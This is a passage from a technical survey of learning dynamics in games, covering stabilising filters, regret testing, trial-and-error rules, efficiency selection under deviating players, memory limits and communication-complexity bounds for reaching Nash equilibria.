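Forecasts are enough in two-player zero-sum games. Toonsi and Shamma prove that, under gradient play, stable filters are also enough for an isolated completely mixed equilibrium in two-player games equivalent to zero-sum games and in networks where every pairwise interaction is zero-sum. In games with two players and two actions each, an unstable filter is necessary only if the game also has a strict equilibrium. In 2023 they left open whether any game without pure equilibria needs an unstable filter.

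### Passive filters and contractive games

A designer who doesn't know the exact game may still know its type. For contractive games, passivity gives a test that depends only on the filter. A system with input $u$ and output $y$ is passive if it has a stored quantity $V \ge 0$ that satisfies

$$\dot V \le u^{\mathsf T} y,$$

where $V$ plays the role of stored energy.

There is an equivalent test for a stable linear filter with one input and one output. The filter multiplies a steady oscillation of angular frequency $\omega$ by a complex number $g(i\omega)$. The filter is passive if the real part of $g(i\omega)$ is never negative at any frequency, and strictly passive if it is always positive, which means the output lags or leads the input by less than a quarter cycle.

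For smooth payoffs, the condition that defines contractive games is equivalent to

$$z^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla F(x)\, z \le 0$$

for every strategy $x$ and every direction $z$ whose entries sum to zero. A game is strictly contractive if $(x-y)^{\mathsf T}(F(x)-F(y)) < 0$ for any two different strategies.

The results below concern single-population games, in which one large population plays against itself and all agents use the same rule. They do not automatically extend to separate players with different rules. The agents use replicator dynamics, with each score equal to the accumulated payoff plus the output of a filter $g$. For a forecast, $g(s) = \gamma\lambda/(s+\lambda)$.

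In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, the proof that a strictly passive filter stabilises isolated interior equilibria adds a stored quantity for the accumulated payoffs to one for the filter. Near the equilibrium, the total changes at the rate

$$\delta p^{\mathsf T} \delta x - (\text{losses in the filter}),$$

where $\delta p$ and $\delta x$ are the deviations of payoffs and strategy. The first term is at most zero because the game is contractive. The losses are positive whenever the filter's memory is away from rest, so the total falls until the memory comes to rest. It can stay at rest only if all actions pay the same, and near an isolated interior equilibrium this happens only at the equilibrium itself.

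In 2026 Abdelraouf and colleagues proved a converse. If a filter is not passive, some strictly contractive game with three or more actions has an interior equilibrium that is unstable under the filtered rule. Their example is

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{(s+1)(s+2)}, \qquad \operatorname{Re} g(i\omega) = \frac{2 - \omega^2}{(2-\omega^2)^2 + 9\omega^2}.$$

The real part is negative for $\omega > \sqrt 2$, or cycles shorter than about 4.4 units of time. The filter smooths the payoffs twice in succession, and when payoffs change this quickly, the two lags add up to more than a quarter of a cycle. The filter that stabilises rock-paper-scissors, $1/(s+1) + 1/(s+2)$, has the same two smoothing stages but adds their outputs instead of feeding one into the other, so its total lag stays below a quarter of a cycle.

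To find a game that defeats the filter, Abdelraouf and colleagues choose an unstable root and work backwards. If ordinary replicator dynamics have an eigenvalue $\mu$ at a uniform equilibrium, the filtered rule has roots where

$$\mu\left(\frac1s + g(s)\right) = 1.$$

The paper's example uses $s = 0.05 + 2i$, which gives $\mu \approx -0.075 + 1.54i$. The real part of $\mu$ is negative, so a strictly contractive game can have this eigenvalue. The resulting game is a version of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of about $2.74$ for a win, $-2.59$ for a loss and $-0.15$ for a tie.

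Ordinary replicator dynamics converge to a stable equilibrium in this game, with small deviations halving about every 9 units of time. The memory added by the filter makes that equilibrium unstable, and deviations along the chosen root double about every 14 units.

This construction needs at least three actions, because with two actions a single population can only move along a line. Abdelraouf and colleagues show that the same filter is stable in every strictly contractive two-action game with linear payoffs.

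Passivity alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Ordinary replicator dynamics correspond to $g = 0$, which is passive but not strictly passive, and they circle forever in standard rock-paper-scissors. Outside contractive games, dynamics with a strictly passive filter can also fail to converge. Forecasts are strictly passive, but they cannot stabilise the equilibrium of the three-action population game above, where the replicator eigenvalue is 1.

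Delays in payoff information have the opposite effect to forecasts. If a replicator player responds to a smoothed payoff $\hat p$ with $\dot{\hat p} = \lambda(p - \hat p)$, the smoothing is equivalent to adding the filter $-1/(s+\lambda)$. This filter acts as a forecast of negative length, and its real part is negative at every frequency. In matching pennies with $\lambda = 1$, the strategies of two such players spiral outwards, and small deviations grow at a rate of about 0.30.

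### Stability at an approximate equilibrium

A designer can avoid these problems by accepting an equilibrium that is not exactly Nash. Abdelraouf and colleagues use a general form of discounted scores,

$$\dot z = -a z + k p, \qquad x = \sigma(z/\tau),$$

where $a$ is the rate of forgetting, $k$ is the weight on new payoffs and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature. The rest points are logit equilibria:

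$$x^* = \sigma\big(\eta F(x^*)\big), \qquad \eta = \frac{k}{a\tau}.$$

At least one exists for any $\eta$, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the linearised game at that point, scaled as for ordinary replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues of the discounted rule are

$$a(-1 + \eta \lambda_i).$$

The $-1$ comes from forgetting and makes all deviations shrink if $\eta$ is small enough. Let $L$ be an upper bound on the size of the linearised dynamics over all strategies. The rest point is stable whenever $\eta < 1/L$. Such a bound exists in every game with continuously differentiable payoffs, so some choice of parameters always makes the rest point stable.

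The cost is a possible payoff loss. With $n$ actions, the earlier bound on this loss becomes

$$\frac{a\tau}{k} \ln n = \frac{\ln n}{\eta}.$$

A lower temperature reduces this bound but raises $\eta$. The stability condition is equivalent to $\tau > kL/a$, so whenever it holds, the error bound exceeds $L \ln n$.

In the three-action population game, the eigenvalues at the uniform equilibrium are $a(-1 + \eta)$ and $a(-1 - \eta)$, so discounted scores stabilise it for any $\eta < 1$. No stable filter could stabilise it under replicator dynamics. The error bound is at least $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, but the actual error is zero because a uniform equilibrium is also a logit equilibrium.

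The rest point usually moves, and it can move a long way. Suppose action 1 pays $2x_1$ and action 2 pays $x_2$, so each pays more as more agents use it. The mixed Nash equilibrium is at $x_1 = 1/3$. With $\eta = 1$, the only logit equilibrium is at about $x_1 = 0.80$. It is stable, but an agent could gain about 0.28 by always using action 1.

The trade-off varies in severity between games, because $\eta < 1/L$ is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In this example, the condition guarantees stability only up to $\eta \approx 1.33$, but a rest point very close to $x_1 = 1$ is still stable at $\eta = 5$, and an agent there can gain only about 0.0001. Lowering the temperature has brought the population close to a strict equilibrium. The trade-off matters more in games like Jordan's, where the only equilibrium is mixed and the rest point becomes unstable at low temperatures.

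### Whether a stabilising rule is a learning rule

Toonsi and Shamma consider rules like player 1's unsuitable as models of learning, and perhaps even irrational. Payoffs of $(1, 0)$ pose the simplest possible learning problem, yet player 1 does worse as it gathers more evidence. Its filter is better described as a controller that holds a particular game at a particular point.

The test with constant payoffs is relevant even to a rule designed for games, where payoffs change while the other players are learning. Player 1 loses nothing at the mixed equilibrium, because both actions give the same payoff, but the rule works only while player 2 continues to respond as the designer expects. A player that doesn't know where its payoffs come from cannot tell whether that condition holds.

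A strict version of the test would also exclude rules that most researchers would call learning. Against constant payoffs of $(1, 0)$, discounted scores with a temperature of 0.5 earn about 0.88 in the long run, short of the maximum of 1. Player 1 with its unstable filter earns almost nothing. The size of the shortfall therefore seems a better criterion than its existence. Discounted scores have a known bound on their loss, which the designer can reduce by lowering the temperature.

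The best-response test also misses some bad rules. Replicator dynamics with delayed payoffs pass it, because the delay stops mattering once payoffs settle. However, Abdelraouf and colleagues found that on the payoff stream $(\sin t, -\sin t)$, a player using these dynamics loses about 0.106 per unit of time. Either fixed action would have earned zero on average, so the player's regret grows without limit.

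Bounded regret rules out both kinds of failure, and it is compatible with some forms of memory. Abdelraouf and colleagues study a rule whose memory follows the player's strategy instead of its payoffs:

$$\dot z = p - \gamma(x - \xi), \qquad \dot \xi = \lambda(x - \xi), \qquad x = \sigma(z).$$

Here $\xi$ is a running average of the strategy, and the player treats an action as less attractive when its probability has recently increased. The rule's regret provably stays below a constant for every payoff stream. In matching pennies with $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, two players using this rule spiral into the equilibrium, with small deviations halving about every 5 units of time. The rule cannot stabilise the mixed equilibrium of the two-action coordination game, but players lose little as a result, since they earn 0.5 there and 1 at either strict equilibrium.

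## Reaching equilibrium by random search

The rules so far change a strategy gradually as payoffs arrive. A player can instead keep its strategy fixed for a long trial, then draw a new one at random if it did badly. Such rules can use only realised payoffs and need no filters fitted to a particular game, and some of them bring play to equilibrium in almost every finite game. The 2003 impossibility theorem does not apply to them because players move at random and remember more than their current strategy.

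### Regret testing

Foster and Young describe their rule in terms of hats and telephone calls. A hat holds $h$ tickets, each with the name of an action on it, so drawing a ticket at random amounts to playing a mixed strategy. With two actions and ten tickets there are eleven possible hats, from no heads tickets to ten. Each player then proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps one hat for a "day" of $s$ rounds. Each round it draws a ticket, plays that action and puts the ticket back.
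2. In any round, with a small probability $\lambda$, a telephone call distracts the player, and it picks an action uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the day, it compares its average payoff from each action during calls with its average payoff when not on the phone. The difference estimates its regret for not having played that action all day.
4. If any of these differences exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, it picks a new hat at random, and every hat has a positive chance. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

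Suppose matching pennies pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the column player's hat gives heads 70% of the time. A row player with five heads tickets out of ten wins about half its ordinary rounds. When it plays heads during calls, it wins about 70% of the time, so its estimated regret is about 0.2. If its tolerance is 0.05, the regret is too high and it changes hats. The column player keeps its hat, even though it has the wrong mixture, because it wins half the time whatever it does.

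Random redrawing gets around this old difficulty with mixed equilibria. If the row player draws a hat with two heads tickets, its regret is 0.32 and the column player's is 0.18, so both redraw at the end of the next day. With probability 1/121, both then pick the hat with five heads tickets.

### Why play stays at equilibrium

No player can tell when the search has succeeded. Even at the equilibrium, a run of bad luck during calls can push an estimated regret above the tolerance and start the search again. The share of time spent at equilibrium therefore depends on how long the search takes compared with the time between these false alarms.

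In the example, at least one player has a regret of at least 0.1 at every pair of hats except the equilibrium pair. If the players detect every regret above 0.05, a calculation over all 121 pairs gives an average search of about 230 days, since both players redraw together roughly every second day. The length of a day has little effect on how many days the search takes, but it strongly affects how often false alarms occur. With calls in 1% of rounds and 100,000 rounds a day, each action gets about 500 test rounds, and a player raises a false alarm on about 5% of days. The players then spend less than a tenth of their days at equilibrium. With 300,000 rounds a day, false alarms occur about once in 4,500 days, and the players spend about 95% of their days at equilibrium.

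Foster and Young prove the general version. Let $m$ be the larger number of actions, and suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If neither player could gain more than $\tau/2$ by deviating, the chance that anyone redraws at the end of the day is at most

$$12m\, e^{-\lambda \tau^2 s / 256m}.$$

If some player could gain more than $2\tau$ and the day is long enough, the chance of a redraw exceeds one half. When neither player has a dominant action, the probability of reaching equilibrium within two days has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the day's length, $s$. A longer day can therefore make departures from equilibrium arbitrarily rare without reducing this bound.

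### From "most of the time" to "for ever"

Foster and Young's guarantee covers every finite two-player game. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable parameters make the players' behaviour an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at each sufficiently late time. The proof's sufficient conditions are extremely conservative. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in matching pennies, they require a tolerance of about 0.0002 and a day of about $7 \times 10^{17}$ rounds.

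The right tolerance also depends on the game, because it must be small relative to how close either player comes to having a dominant strategy. The proof therefore gives no single setting for all games. Foster and Young remove this limitation by tightening the parameters in stages, slowly enough that each stage has time to work. The players' behaviour then converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player game. The chance of being far from equilibrium on a given date goes to zero, but the players may still move away from it from time to time, less and less often.

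In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi obtain a stronger result for any number of players. In almost all finite games, the mixed strategies converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium, and in the remaining games they converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Players in the basic version also redraw occasionally after passing the test, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The final version makes most late redraws local so that players don't keep moving between equilibria.

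In stage $l$ of Talebi's schedule, with $\varepsilon_l = 2^{-l}$, a player whose regret is at least $\varepsilon_l^{2/3}$ redraws its strategy from the whole simplex. If its regret is smaller but still above the tolerance, it redraws only within $\sqrt{\varepsilon_l}$ of the strategy it held when the stage began, unless it has already made a global redraw in that stage. In stage 10, the threshold for a global redraw is a regret of about 0.01, and a local redraw keeps each probability within about 0.03 of its value at the start of the stage.

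In a variant for players who see only their realised payoffs, each player uses a few rounds of each block to test every action. The blocks grow, so the share of rounds spent testing tends to zero, but players have to keep track of ever longer stretches of the past. All players must also start their blocks and change their parameters at the same moments, which is a demanding requirement because, in principle, they need not know that anyone else exists. Talebi conjectures that convergence fails without this synchronisation.

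### Trial and error with moods

A simpler rule searches only for pure equilibria and needs no statistics. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives each player a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods. A content player usually repeats its benchmark action but tries another with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The table shows how a content player responds to its payoff.

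| Mood and action | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, repeating | Becomes watchful | Stays content | Becomes hopeful |
| Content, experimenting | Stays content, drops the experiment | Stays content, drops the experiment | Stays content, adopts the new action and payoff |
| Watchful, repeating | Becomes discontent | Becomes content | Becomes hopeful |
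| Hopeful, repeating | Becomes watchful | Becomes content | Becomes content, adopts the higher payoff |

A discontent player picks actions uniformly at random. After each action, it becomes content with a probability that is strictly between 0 and 1 and can depend on its new and old payoffs. If it becomes content, its latest action and payoff become its benchmarks.

In one coordination game, two players each get 0.8 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The row player starts out content with A and the column player with B, both with a benchmark payoff of 0. If the row player tries B, both get 0.5, and the row player adopts B at once. The column player becomes hopeful because its payoff rose without a change in its own action. It then gets 0.5 again and takes that as its new benchmark, so one experiment has brought the players to an equilibrium.

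Leaving (B, B) is harder. If the row player tries A, both get 0. The row player returns to B, and the column player is watchful for one round and then content again. The benchmarks change only if two experiments coincide or follow each other closely. The row player might try A in two consecutive rounds, which makes the column player discontent, or both might try A together and move to the better equilibrium. At (A, A), a joint experiment with B lowers both payoffs, so the players can leave only after one of them repeats an experiment. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, such a repetition happens about once in 5,000 rounds.

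Young's theorem depends on this difference between one experiment and two. If a game has a pure equilibrium and meets a condition called interdependence, players spend nearly all their time at pure equilibria as $\varepsilon$ becomes small. Young puts the share of rounds at $1 - \varepsilon$ or more, which is slightly too high because, with two players, experiments alone take up almost $2\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

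Interdependence means that any group short of all the players can change the payoff of someone outside it. The proof uses this to show how discontent can spread. A discontent player tries actions at random, and these can change some content player's payoff. If they lower it for two rounds, that player becomes discontent too. If they can only raise it, two rounds at the higher payoff raise the player's benchmark, and two rounds back at the old payoff then make the player discontent. Once everyone is discontent, they can by chance pick an equilibrium and all become content in the same round.

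When a game has several pure equilibria, the formula for becoming content again affects which one the players favour. Talebi simulated a game with two pure equilibria under three such formulas. The players spent about 12%, 47% or 71% of the time at one equilibrium, depending on the formula.

### Selecting the best outcome for the group

Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao turned this sensitivity into a design principle. Their rule, which *On the Fragility of Efficiency* uses as its test case, has only two moods. With $N$ players and payoffs between 0 and 1, a content player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$, where $c \ge N$. If its action or payoff differs from its benchmark, or if it is already discontent, it accepts its current situation with probability

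$$\varepsilon^{\,1-u},$$

where $u$ is the payoff it has just received. Otherwise it is discontent and keeps picking actions at random.

Discontent players are more likely to accept an outcome that gives them high payoffs. The probability that all $N$ discontent players accept an outcome at once is the product of their separate probabilities, $\varepsilon^{N - W}$, where $W$ is the sum of their payoffs. This probability is highest when $W$ is largest. Experiments disturb every outcome about equally often, so in interdependent games the players eventually spend nearly all their time at an outcome that maximises $W$.

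In the coordination game, both equilibria satisfy the individual players, but the total payoff is 1.6 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B). With $c = 2$, the players spend about 11 times as long at (A, A) as at (B, B) when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and about 48 times as long when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The preference for (A, A) strengthens slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks because the ratio of these times grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-0.6}$.

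The rule can select an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.5 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 0.8 and 0 when one player defects alone, it selects mutual cooperation. Pradelski and Young, in *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, give a rule that, in almost all games with a pure equilibrium, selects one with the highest total payoff. In the same prisoner's dilemma, their rule selects mutual defection, the only equilibrium. If a game has no pure equilibrium, the time players spend at each outcome depends on its total payoff and on the most that any player could gain there by deviating.

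### What one deviating player can do

Turbines on a wind farm could use Marden, Young and Pao's rule to raise total power, but one turbine might be faulty or follow different instructions. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* studies which outcomes play reaches as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero in interdependent games where every player except one follows the rule.

A player who acts at random keeps everyone else discontent, so all joint actions occur equally often. A player who always takes the same action can also do harm, even if the action is the right one. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player always cooperates, the other gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so it learns to defect. The result is worse in a three-player example, where the players reach a total payoff of 1 if they all follow the rule. If the third player instead always takes its action from that best outcome, the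 first player's payoff no longer depends on the second's action. The first player then chooses the action that gives it 0.1 instead of 0, and the total falls to 0.2.

No other completely uncoupled rule avoids this problem in every interdependent game. The proof changes the second player's payoff in the three-player example so that the first player's selfish choice is also best for the group. The first player receives the same payoffs in both versions, so it cannot tell which action is best for the group. The corresponding result for a randomly acting player is much less informative, since no rule could keep play at one outcome while a player keeps acting at random.

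A deviating player can also act in its own interest. The study generalises the acceptance probability to $\varepsilon^{b(1-u)}$, with $0 < b \le 1$. If player $j$ uses $b_j$ while the others use $b$, play settles on outcomes that maximise

$$\sum_{i \ne j} U_i + \frac{b_j}{b}\, U_j.$$

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can double its own weight in this sum by raising its $b$ from one half to 1. Defecting alone then scores $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, while mutual cooperation scores $1.5$, so the player gets 0.8 and its partner gets nothing. A designer can prevent this particular manipulation by setting everyone's $b$ to 1, the maximum.

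A more elaborate deviation works even then. The deviating player doesn't experiment when content, but becomes discontent of its own accord with probability $\varepsilon^{\Phi(u)}$ and accepts a new situation with probability $\varepsilon^{\Psi(u)}$. The function $\Phi$ increases with its payoff and $\Psi$ decreases. Let $u^*$ be its highest possible payoff and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between any two of its payoffs. If

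$$\Phi(u^*) - \Psi(u^*) > N - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(u^* - \Delta) - \Psi(u^* - \Delta) < 0,$$

play settles only on outcomes that give the deviating player $u^*$. With the functions in the study's example and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the player breaks off mutual cooperation in about a third of rounds, but gives up its best outcome only about once in 800. Its restlessness upsets the others until they settle on something that suits it.

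Every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff gives some player in some game a reason to deviate. The player can follow the rule but feed it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could treat 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The others then behave as they would in a game with those payoffs, where the total is largest when the deviating player alone defects. These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. For a fleet with one owner, the result about faulty players matters more than the one about selfish players.

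### How much a rule must remember

Hart and Mas-Colell asked in 2006 how much memory random search needs when players know their own payoff functions and see everyone's actions. One round is too little even for pure equilibria, as this game shows:

| | Column: γ | Column: α | Column: β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: γ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row: α | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: β | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

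The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). In every cell, at least one player is already making a best response. Suppose it is the row player. In some other game, the row player has the same payoffs and this cell is the only pure equilibrium, so a rule that guarantees convergence must keep the row player where it is. An uncoupled rule must then do the same here. It follows that only a player who is not best-responding can move. When just one player is at γ, the other is already best-responding and stays put, so play never reaches (γ, γ) from any other cell. (If each player always has a unique best response, one round is enough for two players, though not for three.)

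With two rounds of recall, a player can repeat its action if the joint action was the same in both rounds and its own action is a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. A player that is already best-responding can therefore keep choosing at random until a joint action repeats, and play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists.

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach than pure ones. Hart and Mas-Colell show that a rule with long but finite recall can make the long-run frequencies of play approach an approximate equilibrium, but it cannot make the players' mixed strategies converge in every game. At a completely mixed equilibrium, chance will eventually produce the same joint action in every round that a player can recall. The player may have the same payoffs in another game where that joint action is the only equilibrium. Because the player's payoffs and recalled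 history are the same in both games, the rule prescribes the same behaviour, even though equilibrium requires the player to randomise in the first game and play a fixed action in the second.

A finite memory solves this problem if the player controls what it records, because the player can store the strategy it has found and stop recording. The players randomise until a block of joint actions repeats exactly, and each then checks whether its own action frequencies in the block are close to a best response. If every player's frequencies pass, all players randomise with those frequencies for ever. For matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, blocks of 40 rounds are long enough to find a 0.2-equilibrium, and the memory must hold 81 rounds.

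Players who see only their realised payoffs face tighter limits. Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. An earlier version of the paper also showed that, with finite memory, even the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium cannot approach 1. Young's rule is consistent with this result because its share stays below 1 for any fixed $\varepsilon$. Approximate equilibria are easier to reach, and a finite-memory rule can play one from some time on with probability 1. According to Talebi's survey, this holds in almost all games but not in all.

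A player that knows only its own payoffs must keep testing other actions, because it has no other way to learn whether one of them gives a higher payoff. Each test disrupts a pure equilibrium, but an approximate equilibrium can include these tests because it allows every player a small probability of choosing another action. Talebi also reports that a little extra information, such as the number of players, restores convergence to pure equilibria in almost all games.

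### Learning or enumeration

Germano and Lugosi describe regret testing as "a kind of exhaustive search", and Talebi considers most of these rules only slightly smarter than that. The description best fits the way a regret tester redraws its strategy. It discards its records after each round of testing, so it draws its hundredth random mixed strategy with no more information than it had for the first. Hart and Mas-Colell's block rule is more extreme. In matching pennies, the chance that 40 random joint actions exactly repeat the previous 40 is about $10^{-24}$.

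Foster and Young also let a player choose hats more sensibly, by nearly always switching to the action that did best during calls, as long as it occasionally picks a hat at random. These random choices are necessary. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if players merely avoid their currently worst action, they cannot reach equilibrium in Jordan's game. Each player there has only two actions, so avoiding the worse one means always playing a best response, and play cycles.

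These rules nevertheless pass a test that the unstable filters failed, in which payoffs are constant at $(1, 0)$. A regret tester with ten-ticket hats and a tolerance of 0.05 rejects every hat except the one that always gives the better action, which it finds after about eleven redraws on average. A player using trial and error adopts the better action the first time they try it.

How much this evidence guides players to equilibrium depends on the game. Young discusses weakly acyclic games, in which a chain of best responses by one player at a time leads from any joint action to a pure equilibrium. In these games, players who simply keep any experiment that raises their payoff will find an equilibrium, and it seems fair to call this learning. In the game with α, β and γ, no chain of individual improvements leads from the four cells without γ to (γ, γ). Trial and error still reaches (γ, γ),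 but only after both players have become discontent and then happen to choose γ together, which has a one in nine chance per round.

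## How long learning from payoffs takes

Regret testing searches almost at random, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of players. More generally, Hart and Mansour (2007) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* that every uncoupled rule needs exponentially many rounds to reach Nash equilibrium in some games.

### Counting the bits that players exchange

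Under an uncoupled rule, a player can learn about the others' payoffs only through their actions. If each of $n$ players has two actions, together they can reveal at most $n$ bits per round. The communication complexity of a problem is the number of bits that the best method exchanges in the worst case. Dividing it by $n$ gives a minimum number of rounds, a connection that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm first made in 2004. In Hart and Mansour's model, players know their own payoff functions and see every action. The same minimum applies to players who see only their realised payoffs, because they know less.

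For pure equilibria, the proof uses a standard problem in which two people each hold a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether their lists share an item. In the worst case, they must exchange as many bits as the catalogue has items.

Suppose the catalogue is the $2^n$ joint actions of $n$ players, who are split into two teams with one list each. Every player gets 2 if the joint action is on their team's list. If it isn't, two members of the team play matching pennies for payoffs of 1 and 0, so one of them always wants to switch. A joint action is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. Finding a pure equilibrium, or establishing that none exists, solves the list problem and so requires the players to exchange at least $2^n$ bits. With 30 players that is about 1.07 billion bits, or at least 36 million rounds.

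Finding a pure equilibrium can take a long time even when one is certain to exist. Hart and Mansour prove a lower bound that grows like $2^{n/2}$ for $n$-player games with four actions per player in which every chain of individual improvements must end.

For mixed equilibria, they use a relative of Jordan's game. Player 2 wants to differ from player 1, and every other player wants to match the player before it, with player 1 matching player $n$. Success pays 1 and failure 0. In addition, player 2 gets a bonus when players 1 and 2 both choose action 1, and the size of the bonus depends on what the remaining $n - 2$ players do. In the only equilibrium, everyone except player 1 chooses each action half the time. Player 1 must choose action 1 with the probability $p$ that makes player 2 indifferent:

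$$p = (1 - p) + p\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{2 - \mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the bonus over all the actions of the remaining players.

Each of the $2^{n-2}$ entries in the bonus table is either zero or a number fixed for that entry. Hart and Mansour choose these numbers so that no two tables have the same average. Player 1 therefore needs a different $p$ for every table, although its own payoffs never change. Only player 2 knows the table, and player 2's actions reveal one bit per round. With 30 players, a deterministic procedure needs at least $2^{28}$ rounds, or about 268 million.

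This second result depends on requiring the exact equilibrium. The probability $p$ is a fraction with an enormous number of digits, but a player who accepts an error of 0.01 would need only a few bits. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, point out that Hart and Mansour's bound is only polynomial in the length of the equilibrium's description.

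### Why correlated equilibrium is cheaper

Hart and Mansour show that players can reach a correlated equilibrium with a polynomial number of bits, even though each player in a 30-player game has about a billion payoffs. The size of the payoff functions alone therefore doesn't explain the exponential bounds.

In Hart and Mansour's procedure, every player privately runs the same algorithm, designed by Christos Papadimitriou. At each step the algorithm proposes a mixed strategy for every player, and each player announces its expected payoff under the proposal. Players never have to describe their payoff functions in full, and the number of steps and the length of the announcements grow only polynomially with the number of players and the number of digits in the payoffs. Hart and Mansour suggest that correlated equilibria are easier to reach than Nash equilibria partly because a correlated equilibrium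 solves a finite list of linear inequalities, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

Players can also reach approximate correlated equilibria quickly in two-player games with many actions. For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, give an uncoupled rule for which the number of rounds grows only as a power of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of actions. For a similar method, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) bounds the communication by a power of $\log N$ whose exponent grows like $1/\varepsilon$. At an error of 0.01 the exponent is of order 100, so such a bound is useful only for rough approximations.

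### Approximate Nash equilibrium is still slow

Hart and Mansour could not extend their argument to approximate Nash equilibria, which always exist and have short descriptions. Nine years later, Babichenko and Rubinstein settled the question by proving that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in some $n$-player games with two actions per player. This holds even if the rule is random and a small fraction of the players may do anything. With two players and $N$ actions each, the number of rounds grows at least as a power of $N$.

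The proof constructs a game in which any approximate equilibrium reveals an end of a long path in a graph. Each player holds part of the information about where the path goes next, so the players must communicate to follow it. A continuous function $f$ encodes the path so that $f(x)$ is close to $x$ only at an end. The players play an imitation game, in which player 1 earns more by choosing a point $x$ close to player 2's point $y$, and player 2 earns more by choosing $y$ close to $f(x)$. At an approximate equilibrium, $x$, $y$ and $f(x)$ nearly coincide, which happens only at an end of the path. Player 2 cannot compute $f$ alone, so the players also announce what they know about the current location as part of their actions, and correct announcements earn more.

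Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the two-player bound to $N^{2 - o(1)}$ bits, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $N$ grows. This is nearly as many bits as it takes to send an entire payoff table. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains that two people can simulate a round of uncoupled play by announcing their chosen actions, which takes about $\log N$ bits per action, so the bound on rounds is almost as large. The simulation assumes that players see actions rather than exact mixed strategies, whose decimal digits could in principle carry unlimited information.

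Checking a proposed equilibrium takes almost no communication, since each player can calculate its own gain from deviating and announce whether it is small enough. Finding a good proposal is the hard part, and it is also what takes time in regret testing. A very loose approximation is easy to find, however. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Göös and Rubinstein cite a method that finds a 0.382-equilibrium by communicating a number of bits polynomial in $\log N$.

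### Rates in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are much easier, because low regret brings the average strategies to equilibrium even when the players' strategies keep cycling. Researchers measure the error of a pair of strategies by its gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

When players see payoff vectors, the gap of their average strategies can shrink like $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. For players with $m$ and $n$ actions, optimistic exponential weights achieves a rate of $\log(mn)/T$, and *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to a constant factor when $m = n$. Hait, Li and colleagues note in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) that the last iterate can also achieve $1/T$. These rates hold for all games of a given size. In a fixed game such as matching pennies, optimistic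 updates eventually converge exponentially fast.

Players who see only their realised payoffs learn more slowly. Their average strategies can converge at the rate $T^{-1/2}$, and no method does better in general. This limit applies even to a gambler with two slot machines, who needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays to tell which machine pays more when their average payoffs differ by $\varepsilon$.

The last iterate converges even more slowly. Fiegel and colleagues proved that its gap cannot shrink faster than $T^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or faster than $T^{-1/4}$ if the guarantee must hold with high probability.

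### Why good play slows down learning

The proof uses a two-by-two game with a hidden number $\theta$ between $-1/12$ and $1/12$. In each round the row player pays the column player either 1 or nothing. The table gives the probability of paying 1.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | $2/3 - \theta$ | $1/3 + \theta$ |
| Row: down | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

In equilibrium, the column player chooses left half the time, whatever $\theta$ is. The row player chooses up with probability $1/(2 - 6\theta)$, which is 0.59 if $\theta = 0.05$ and 0.43 if $\theta = -0.05$, so the row player has to learn the sign of $\theta$.

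If the column player chooses left with probability $1/2 + \delta$, choosing up costs the row player on average

$$\tfrac12 + \delta\left(\tfrac13 - 2\theta\right).$$

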